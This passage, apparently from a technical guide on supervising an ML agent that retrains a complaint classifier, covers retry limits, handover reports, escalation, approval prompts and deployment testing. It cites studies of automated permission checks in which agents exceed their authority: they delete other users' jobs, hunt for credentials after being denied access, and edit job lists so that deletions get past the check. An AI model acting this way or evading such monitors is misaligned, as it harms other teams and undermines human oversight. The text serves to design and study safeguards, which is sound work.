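A company can set its own limit from its records of past faults. Let $\pi$ be the share of faults that are temporary, and $h$ the chance that a retry succeeds if the fault is temporary. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the next one works is

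$$s_k = h \cdot \frac{\pi(1-h)^k}{\pi(1-h)^k + 1 - \pi}$$

The agent should retry while $s_k c_\ell > c_r$, where $s_k$ is the chance that retry $k$ succeeds, $c_\ell$ is the cost of asking a person and $c_r$ is the cost of a retry. For example, if 90 per cent of failed database connections are temporary and a retry clears 60 per cent of those, the first retry has a 54 per cent chance of success.

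| Failed retries so far | Chance the fault is temporary | Chance the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 54% |
| 1 | 78% | 47% |
| 2 | 59% | 35% |
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |

An engineer's help costs $30. If a retry leaves the training computers idle for four minutes, at a cost of $2, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 7 per cent, so the agent should retry up to five times. If each retry restarts the training job and uses $10 of computing before it fails again, the limit is three. The agent should never risk a $300 run just to check whether a fault has gone, since a small test query would show the same thing.

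The formula assumes that conditions can improve between attempts. A job that runs out of memory will run out again unless the agent changes something, such as the number of complaints it processes at once. Retrying a refused password may lock the account, so the agent should check its access and hand over early.

### Budgets and progress checks for long runs

The complaint agent can find many faults before the ten-hour run by doing a five-minute trial on a few hundred complaints. The trial can cover every stage, including saving the model and calculating its score, and costs $2.50 at $30 an hour. Without it, a mistake in the output folder's name might not appear until the agent tries to save the finished model.

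During the run, the agent should save checkpoints, copies of the model and its training state from which the job can continue. Frequent checkpoints use up computing time, while infrequent ones mean losing more work in a crash. If each takes time $\delta$ to save, and crashes happen on average every $M$ hours, saving every $\tau$ hours costs roughly this share of the run:

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

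The cost is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$. If saving takes one minute and crashes come every 30 hours, the agent should save once an hour. A crash then loses half an hour of training on average, worth $15. Without checkpoints, a crash in the ninth hour would lose at least $240 of training.

The agent also needs to detect when a job is running but making no progress. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it enters an error loop or makes no meaningful progress for several steps. Loops are easier to detect, but looking only for repeated commands would miss many stuck agents. In ImpasseBench, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls, on average, after there was enough evidence that the execution service was gone. Exact repeats made up 79 per cent of Kimi's calls but only 6 per cent of Haiku's.

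During a training run, ordinary code could check every 15 minutes that the number of completed training steps has risen and that the training error is still a valid number. If the step count hasn't risen, the agent should look for a fault. If the error is no longer a valid number, the agent should stop the job immediately, because further training would be wasted. The validation error can stop improving for a while in a normal run, so the agent should stop the job for that reason only if the error is clearly worse than in earlier runs at the same point.

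The company should set separate budgets for the training job and for attempts to repair it. It might allow $450 for a run that should cost $300, and $30 for diagnosing a fault, since an engineer's help costs about that much. The repair budget should cover the whole job, because a cap on repairs to one script, like ML-Master's, wouldn't stop the agent from writing ten new scripts that all need the same locked database.

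An agent should keep part of each budget for stopping properly. In ImpasseBench, the software ended any run that reached step 80, so the agent had no chance to write a final report. If the complaint agent stops repair work with a tenth of its budget left, it can still save the job and explain the problem.

### What to put in a handover report

Hassan and colleagues warn that greater automation often shifts risk from doing the work to supervising it, with fragile handoffs as one example. An engineer who takes over from an agent shouldn't have to read hundreds of log entries to find out what happened. The agent's handover report should give the fault, the evidence for it, the fixes tried, the state of the work, what remains unverified, the help needed, and what must happen before work resumes.

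Agents often write incomplete handover reports. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to rate 3,149 reports, and it rated 74.1 per cent sufficient for someone to act on immediately. Nearly all the reports fully described the fault, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7 per cent only partly described progress and verification, and nearly all the insufficient reports had this gap. Kimi handed over in 82 per cent of runs with lasting barriers, but only 53 per cent of its reports were sufficient.

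Terra rated its own model's reports highest, although it didn't know which model had written each one, and the researchers haven't measured whether people would agree with its ratings. The ratings cover what the reports contained but don't establish that it was true. Still, the missing information is easy to request, since a form can require the agent to list its saved work, unfinished work and untested results before it can submit.

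For the failed training job, the complaint agent might write:

> My account has been unable to read the complaints database since 23:10, just over three hours into the training run. The error is "access denied". Other services respond normally, and the account settings show that my read permission ended then. I retried once after a minute and tried the backup copy I'm allowed to use, but was denied access to that too. I have not tried any other account. Three of the ten hours of training are complete. I saved a checkpoint at 23:00, confirmed that it loads, and released the computers. The new classifier has no test score, and I haven't checked the last batch of complaints it read. I need someone to restore read access to the complaints table or tell me that it ended on purpose. I don't need permission to change anything. I'll resume when my account can read one complaint, and the remaining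 training will cost about $210. Until then, the job stays paused and the current classifier stays in service.

In the request, the agent acknowledges that someone may have withdrawn access deliberately. It asks only for the access the job needs, so the engineer can fix the problem without giving the agent new powers.

### When nobody answers

The engineer may not see the report until morning, so the company has to decide beforehand what happens in the meantime. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a support agent that asks which of a customer's two orders to cancel and uses a default if nobody answers within a set time. A default can settle a question like this, but it can't restore database access or authorise the agent to use another account.

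For the training job, the safe default is to save the work, release the computers and leave the existing classifier running. Stopping would be unsafe if the fault affected the classifier in service, because new complaints would go unsorted and a report of a gas leak could sit unread. In that case, the default should be to send every complaint to staff, even though they would have to read many billing queries.

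The company also has to name the people the agent should contact. In *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes an ordered list, so the request moves to the next person if the first can't be reached. While a decision is pending, software outside the agent blocks changes to everything under its control, and if time runs out, the session enters a defined timeout state. The proposal addresses three failures: acting without authority, stalling without telling anyone, and continuing after the job is called off.

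While the complaint agent's training job is paused, the company could block changes to that job alone and let the agent continue unrelated work. Blocking every change would be stricter than necessary.

How soon the agent should contact the next person depends on how much harm waiting would do. Once the agent has released its computers, pausing the job does little more than delay it, and the report can wait until 9:00. If new complaints aren't being sorted, about 23 will build up each hour on average, including two or three urgent ones, so the agent should alert the engineer on duty at once and try the next person if nobody responds within a few minutes.

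Sending a message doesn't guarantee that anyone has taken over. In *CHAP*'s example of a shift handover, the recipient has to accept before the system reassigns the tasks. The complaint agent should likewise keep its request open and keep checking that the safe default is working until a named person accepts the request.

### Resuming the job

When the engineer reports at 9:00 that access is back, the agent should read one complaint to make sure access works. It should also check that the manager still wants the job done, because someone may have cancelled it or trained another classifier overnight. Then it should load the checkpoint and confirm that the model gets the same validation score as when the agent saved it.

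The data may also have changed. About 230 new complaints have arrived in the ten hours since the fault, and staff may have corrected some old labels. If the agent continues, it will train the first part of the run on one version of the data and the rest on another. It can avoid this by saving a fixed copy of the training data at the start. If the manager has changed the definition of "urgent" in the meantime, the agent should start again with new labels, even though this wastes the $90 already spent.

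A repair shouldn't give the agent a new budget. In the monitor experiment, Chen and colleagues let resumed runs use only the steps left from the original 80, and allowed one repair per run. The complaint agent could follow the same rule and hand over immediately, with the first report attached, if access fails again for the same reason. It should also record how long the fault lasted and how many retries failed, because the company needs those figures to set its next retry limit.

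## Approving risky actions during a run

An agent with full access to the database can keep working without asking for help, but some of its possible actions would be hard to undo, such as deleting a finished model or sending customers' complaints to another company. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action before it runs. But people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, so the company has to choose which actions need approval.

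### Sorting actions into four groups

As with the project's larger decisions, the need for a person's approval depends on whether someone can undo the action and whether the agent has the authority to take it. It also depends on how far the effects spread beyond the agent's own work, for instance to other teams or to customers.

An agent's lack of authority is easy to overlook because the action itself may look ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

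| Action by the complaint agent | Can someone undo it? | What does it reach? | Does the agent have authority? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training complaints | Nothing changes | Its own work | Yes | Runs it |
| Edit the training script | Yes, from the saved versions | Its own work | Yes | Runs it |
| Start a $300 training run | No, the money is spent | The project's budget | Yes, within the budget | Checks it automatically |
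| Delete checkpoints from its own finished runs | Only by repeating the runs | Its own work | Yes, if the task includes tidying up | Checks it automatically |
| Start a run that would exceed the budget | No | Money meant for other work | No | Asks a person |
| Delete checkpoints from a shared folder | Only by repeating other people's runs | Other teams | No | Asks a person |
| Send complaints to an outside service | No | Customers | No | Refuses |
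| Change its own permissions | Perhaps too late | Everything it could then do | No | Refuses |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies the rules that refuse actions first, then the rules that permit them, and leaves the remaining actions to a person. If the permissions came first, a general permission to upload files could override the ban on sending complaints outside.

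Ordinary code should sort actions by risk. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that text the agent has read could mislead a language model into rating a dangerous action as low-risk. The guidance lets a model advise, as long as fixed rules recheck its advice. For a training run, the check can be a single line of code that compares the estimated cost with the remaining budget.

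AWS calls for a reviewer even for low-risk changes, which is stricter than the table. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents edit files in the user's project without asking but requires confirmation every time they submit a workflow. Confirming every submission would be impractical for a system like Meta's MLE agents 2.0, which tested 1,097 candidates in a month. A spending limit gives the engineers similar protection without the interruptions.

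An agent can overstep just by reading files. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an access error and began searching settings files for other credentials to use. The complaint agent should therefore be allowed to read only named folders, and no passwords or access keys.

The company can also make some actions safer instead of reviewing them. If "delete" moves checkpoints to a folder that empties after 30 days, a mistake takes minutes to fix during that time, and the agent can delete checkpoints without asking. The company pays only for a month's extra storage. Nothing similar works for complaints sent to another company, because nobody can take them back once the recipient has read them.

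### How an automated check works

Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It lets the agent read files and edit those in its project. A language model decides whether to allow almost any other action, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and requests to outside services. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it.

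The model works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, the filter flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the review reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent. But the review also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent in 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after review could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

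When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most blocks don't interrupt anyone.

### Comparing people with the check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and approved or refused the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

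| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

About 17 per cent of testers caught a planted command when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent did when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

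In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requested actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. People reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests they think harder about plans, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

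The study has clear limits. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The planted commands were obvious, so the 89 per cent may not hold for subtler ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, agrees that the check is better than constant prompts. However, he points to the 11 per cent it missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

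Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker because Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more dangerous work and would look worse even if both methods were equally good. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

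### What a prompt is worth

Like the threshold for escalating a decision, the case for a prompt comes down to costs. Let $r$ be the chance that an action is harmful, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $H$ the cost of the harm and $c$ the cost of the reviewer's time. The prompt pays for itself when

$$r\,d\,H > c$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $2,000, and each approval prompt takes 15 seconds of an engineer's time, which costs $0.25 at $60 an hour.

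| Review | Share of harmful actions caught | Harm prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | $0.27 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.10 |
| Auto mode | 89% | $1.78 |
| Person added to auto mode | Another 0.6% | $0.01 |

At the average detection rate, an approval prompt prevents barely enough harm to cover its cost. After a reviewer has seen 50 prompts, each further prompt loses $0.15. Asking a tired reviewer would be worthwhile only if at least one action in 400 were harmful. Adding a person to auto mode costs $0.25 and prevents about $0.01 of harm.

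Auto mode's wrongful blocks cost little by comparison. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, they would add less than half a cent per action if an engineer spent a minute resolving each one.

The calculation is different for a rare decision where a mistake would be expensive. If deleting a shared folder of checkpoints has a 2 per cent chance of destroying $20,000 of other teams' work, even a reviewer who catches a tenth of such mistakes prevents an average of $40 of harm per deletion reviewed. The company should ask a person to approve that deletion and give them more than 15 seconds to review it.

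### Why an earlier test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode, which did much worse. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files such as checkpoints, remove old branches of code or restart services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 actions (81.0 per cent).

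Auto mode missed some unauthorised actions because it doesn't review edits to files inside the project, on the reasoning that people can inspect and undo them later. In AmPermBench, the project folder also held the lists of jobs and stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual deletion command, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode didn't check the edit. In the stored-file tasks, auto mode missed 78 of the 84 unauthorised actions, and 49 of the 78 were file edits.

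Even among the actions it reviewed, auto mode missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. The main reason is probably that Ji and colleagues made the requests deliberately ambiguous and gave permitted and forbidden targets very similar names. For example, it is unclear whether a user who writes "My stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" wants anything deleted. The August study, by contrast, used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for.

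Anthropic's 52 real cases show the same weakness. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the two measure different kinds of work. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, so the current version may do better.

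More than half of the agent's attempted changes in AmPermBench went beyond what the user had authorised, so an agent should ask a question before acting on a vague clean-up request. If the manager tells the complaint agent to "clear out the old checkpoints", the agent should reply with a list of the ones it would delete. The company should also treat an edit to the file that lists the checkpoints as a deletion.

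A check can also miss harm when the command doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command meant to delete temporary build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code, because a separate file determines what the command does.

A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated workspace, records what changed and gives the changes to a language model to review. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. On tasks where a tool concealed the damage, harm occurred in 71.6 per cent of runs without approval, 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 7.8 per cent with Caper. The auto mode runs used an OpenAI model to make the decisions, so the 62.7 per cent figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own product. Caper blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless versions of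 these tasks, but its model blocked 61.8 per cent of them without the record of changes.

The complaint agent could test a clean-up script on a copy of the folder and see which checkpoints disappear. It can't test an expensive training run this way, because a full trial would cost as much as the run. If an action could send data outside the company, the test has to run without a network connection, because restoring the folder afterwards won't bring the data back.

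### How supervision weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than a person can read them, and the person has to judge the agent's actions while also pursuing their own goal. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

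Two biases make this worse: automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. An approval prompt encourages both because it shows the agent's proposal first.

Over time, the person may lose the skill that made their review useful. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over routine work, its operators get less practice, yet they still have to handle rare and difficult failures. At the complaint company, staff who once read hundreds of complaints a week learned the many ways customers describe a gas leak. If staff now see only what the classifier sends them, new hires may never learn this, leaving the company with nobody who can tell when the classifier is wrong.

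Poor reviewing could make the agents worse. If developers train agents using each approval as a sign of success, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve.

The evidence is stronger for inattention than for lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into older kinds of automation and on early studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those settings differ greatly from an engineer approving training runs. Inattention also occurs with coding agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

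Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much more likely to review its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents approved actions without close review more often. They may have been heavier users, although the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

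Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for people to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People may still adapt, but a company can't safely wait for that to happen.

Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that explanations help but can also create misplaced trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports this reply. In one of its studies, an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

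### Fewer and larger reviews

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people only about decisions that need their judgement and grouping related actions into one review. They also suggest rotating reviewers, scheduling breaks and having staff regularly do the work without AI. The complaint company could ask each employee to sort 50 random complaints a month without seeing the classifier's answers. This would maintain their sorting skills and produce some labels.

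Prompts to approve a single command usually give people little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most show one line of code, while requests to approve a plan or a file edit contain much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned prompts off or otherwise approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

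People do better when they see a few actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. Participants who were asked to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven, more than four times the detection rate in Anthropic's study. The prompts described effects, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and more than a third of them should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert.

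Suppose the complaint agent takes 1,000 actions a week, one of them harmful. Asking a person to approve every action would cost $250 in reviewer time and prevent $272 of harm at the average detection rate of 13.6 per cent. If rules could pick out 20 actions that account for 80 per cent of the risk, and a reviewer spent two minutes on each and caught 60 per cent of the harmful ones, the company would spend $40 and prevent $960 of harm. The 60 per cent figure comes from Yan's much simpler task, but even at 13.6 per cent, the 20 reviews would prevent about $218 of harm.

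The rules have to settle the other 980 actions. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions that those rules sent back to them. The group blocked only about 40 per cent of all unauthorised actions, so writing the rules gave them no extra protection.

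In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent of developers said that large changes, or changes across many files, were hard to review. A batch should therefore contain only actions that depend on the same decision. The complaint agent can ask about three training runs at once if they test one idea, but a folder deletion added to the same request would be easy to miss.

The wording should make the consequences obvious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. "Run cleanup.py?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. The complaint agent could ask instead:

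> May I permanently delete 14 checkpoints from the shared folder? Twelve are from my finished runs, and I have saved the final models elsewhere. The other two are from the billing team's run last week, and I can't tell whether the team still needs them. Repeating that run would cost about $600. Deleting only my twelve would free enough space for the next training run.

The request shows the reviewer where the risk is and offers a safer choice. Approval for the twelve files should cover only those files. AWS allows standing permissions for routine actions but advises limiting each one to a specific command, pattern of settings or resource, and making it easy to withdraw. Users often grant much broader permissions. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed any Python program. Auto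 mode ignores such broad rules because a Python program can delete checkpoints that the agent would otherwise need approval to delete.

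## Approving a retrained model for deployment

Replacing the deployed classifier is the most far-reaching action the complaint agent can propose, because it changes how the company sorts every later complaint. Nobody can judge the replacement from a one-line approval prompt, because the evidence comes from a series of tests over several weeks. The company has to decide which results a program can check and which the complaints manager should see.

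### When to retrain

An agent can retrain a model without asking, provided the run is within budget, because a new model affects nobody until it is deployed. The trigger can be a schedule, measured errors passing a limit, or a change in the incoming data.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining triggers in 3,933 simulated runs with a cap on the number of retrainings. The correct answers changed halfway through each run, suddenly, gradually or back and forth between two states. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

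| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Errors above a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test for a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best except when the data went back and forth. There the error limit led, but its lead could be due to chance. The error limit often reacted to noise. When retraining was quick, the limit triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before a sudden change and none afterwards, because it had used up the allowance. The statistical test mostly missed gradual changes.

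The cap makes false alarms look worse than they would be for a company that can pay for another run. But every label arrived immediately, which helped the triggers that depend on measured errors. A schedule is a sensible default for the complaint company, whose labels arrive late and in batches.

Changes in the inputs are a weaker reason to retrain. In a set of card transactions that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the model's performance did not reliably fall. Following Google Cloud's advice to retrain when the data's statistical patterns change could therefore waste money. Before retraining, the complaint agent should check the error rate on newly labelled complaints.

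Dasari also tested models that learned a little from every new label, and found that never retraining them worked about as well as retraining them on any trigger. But if the complaint company's model learned continuously, no one would have a chance to test a new version before customers depended on it.

Waiting for approval can also reduce how often a model is retrained. In Dasari's simulations, a retraining could not start while another was in progress, so a delay of 520 steps on a 500-step schedule halved the number of retrainings. A two-week schedule will have the same problem if testing and approval take three weeks.

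### Weighing retraining against a stale model

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

where $R$ is the number of retrainings and $e_t$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the model then in service. The weight $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose retraining the complaint classifier costs $500, made up of $300 for computing and $200 for people's time. The company receives about 16,700 complaints a month and loses $1 per error, so $\alpha$ is 0.03. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for more than three months.

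Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the error rates of current and future models from the records of past ones, and retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without it. It had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices with $\alpha$ at 0.9, it retrained 0.1 times on average for a total cost of 2.69, while a common drift detector retrained once for a cost of 3.27. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the difference was smaller, with costs of 2.24 and 2.47. Drift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining, so they do best when that cost is low, as it is for the complaint company.

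Retraining less often can also save money with little loss of accuracy. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared regular retraining with updates triggered by drift over nine years. The triggered updates cut the cost from 45 units to 12, while the model's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 66.1 to 64.1 per cent. The saving may be larger than the paper reports, because the updates it lists are one retraining at 5 units and two recalibrations at 1 unit each, which total only 7.

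If errors grow steadily, the company can calculate its schedule. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining, $g$ the monthly rise in the error rate, $N$ the number of complaints a month and $v$ the cost of an error. The cheapest interval in months is

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{gNv}}$$

If the error rate rises by one point a month, the formula gives a retraining interval of about two and a half months, or about five retrainings a year. It assumes that each retraining restores the original error rate.

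A known event can justify retraining ahead of schedule. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of missing the shift. If retraining costs $500 and a new promise of same-day repairs might cause $1,500 of errors before the next scheduled retraining, the agent should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds one in three. The manager should tell the agent about such promises, because their effects may take weeks to detect in the data.

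The harm from a stale model also depends on what people use it for. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures staleness on the queries a model receives. For example, a classifier that is out of date about a discontinued tariff does the company almost no harm if nobody complains about that tariff any more.

### From data checks to rollback

A retrained model should pass through several tests before it handles every complaint.

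| Step | What can pass automatically | What should reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Fields, formats and missing values match the last training run | A field whose meaning has changed |
| Offline comparison | Errors cost no more overall, and every group stays within its limit | A gain for one group at another's expense |
| Silent run | Speed, failures and the share marked urgent stay within limits | Urgent complaints that only the old model caught |
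| Small share of traffic | Continuing while results stay within limits | The decision to start |
| Online test | Collecting results until a preset date | Whether the benefit is worth the side effects |
| Full release | Raising the share of traffic in stages | Final approval |
| Rollback | Restoring the old model when a result passes its limit | The cause, and whether to try again |

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a similar sequence on a platform that runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month, too many for people to check each one. One of Uber's data rules is to fill in missing values the same way in training and in service. If the complaint agent replaced a missing date with the year 1970 in training and with today's date in service, the classifier would pass its offline tests and then misclassify live complaints.

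The offline comparison by group is hard to automate with a small test set. The 400 new test complaints include about 40 urgent ones, or about five in each of the eight regions, so one missed complaint lowers a region's catch rate by about 20 percentage points. The agent should report the counts as well as the percentages, and ask staff to label more complaints from any region that looks worse.

In a silent run, also called shadow testing, the new model processes live complaints alongside the old one, and the company records the new model's answers but doesn't act on them. Uber uses this for more than 75 per cent of its critical online applications. The automated version mainly checks whether the predictions have shifted, which doesn't show whether the new predictions are right.

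The complaint company can find out cheaply by having staff label only the complaints on which the two models disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right each time. Over two weeks, about 7,700 complaints arrive. If the models disagree on 4 per cent of them, staff label 308, at a cost of $154. The results might be:

| | Only the new model was right | Only the old model was right |
|---|---|---|
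| Urgent complaints | 40 | 25 |
| Other complaints | 140 | 103 |

The new model made 52 fewer errors, a gain of 0.7 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about three times in 1,000. A program can do that calculation, but the manager should read the 25 urgent complaints that the new model missed. If most of them mention a smell of gas, she should reject the model despite its better total. As with other labelling, staff should label the complaints before seeing either model's answer. They also need to check a random sample, because checking only the disagreements would miss complaints that both models get wrong.

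Giving the new model a tenth of the traffic mostly tests the system around it. That share is about 55 complaints a day, five or six of them urgent, which is enough to reveal crashes and slow responses quickly but not a small fall in accuracy. Uber's automatic rollback similarly responds to error rates, delays and processor use. In an older post about releasing software features, Uber calculated that it takes about 18,000 users to rule out a 3 per cent fall in a typical metric with 90 per cent confidence. The complaint company would need a month to receive that many complaints across all its traffic.

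The online test is still worth running because it measures effects on customers, such as how long people with urgent complaints wait for a reply. It can also reveal side effects. In its test, for example, Meta found that people searched more and that the page was slower.

The agent should roll back a faulty new model without waiting for approval, since every hour of delay exposes more customers to the fault. It should keep the old model ready and practise restoring it before the release. If the fault is in the incoming data, the old model may fail too, so the system should send every complaint to staff.

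### Why a thousand candidates need a fresh test

An agent that tries enough useless changes will find some that appear to work. If it tests 1,000 of them with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 50 will pass. Even if 20 of the 1,000 changes help and the test detects 80 per cent of those, the agent gets about 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of its apparent successes are false.

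The best candidate's score is also misleading. Suppose each useless candidate disagrees with the old model on 16 of the 400 complaints used to compare models, and has an even chance of being right on each. Among 1,000 independent candidates, the luckiest will typically be right on 14 of the 16. It will appear to lower the error rate from 12.5 to 9.5 per cent, although it would do no better than the old model on new complaints.

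The simplest protection is a test set that the agent can't read and can use only once. The agent can compare any number of candidates on other data, but it has to choose one and stop changing it before a separate program runs the final test. A useless candidate then has a 5 per cent chance of passing, however many others the agent tried. If the candidate fails and the agent revises it after seeing the result, the test set has become part of the search. Replacing it would cost $200 at the company's price of 50 cents a label.

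The silent run is another fresh test, because the complaints arrive after the agent has made its choice. It's also more precise than the test on 400 complaints. If the models are equally good, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 0.2 points in the silent run, compared with 1 point in the smaller test.

If the agent wants to test several finalists on the same data, it has to correct for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent limit by that number. Dasari used a less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which works as follows:

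1. For each of $m$ finalists, calculate the p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the change were useless.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first one above its limit, and reject that finalist and all the later ones.

With four finalists and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the corrected significance limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Two finalists pass, whereas three would have passed without the correction. Correcting for all 1,000 candidates would lower the limit for the best candidate to 0.00005, so many real improvements would fail. Choosing one candidate and giving it a fresh test is usually better.

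Repeated testing over time causes the same problem. If each test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate and the agent takes one useless finalist to a fresh test every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46 per cent. Checking a live test ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first good result raises the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. The agent should set a live test's end date before it starts and stop early only if the model is causing harm.

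### Setting limits on secondary measures

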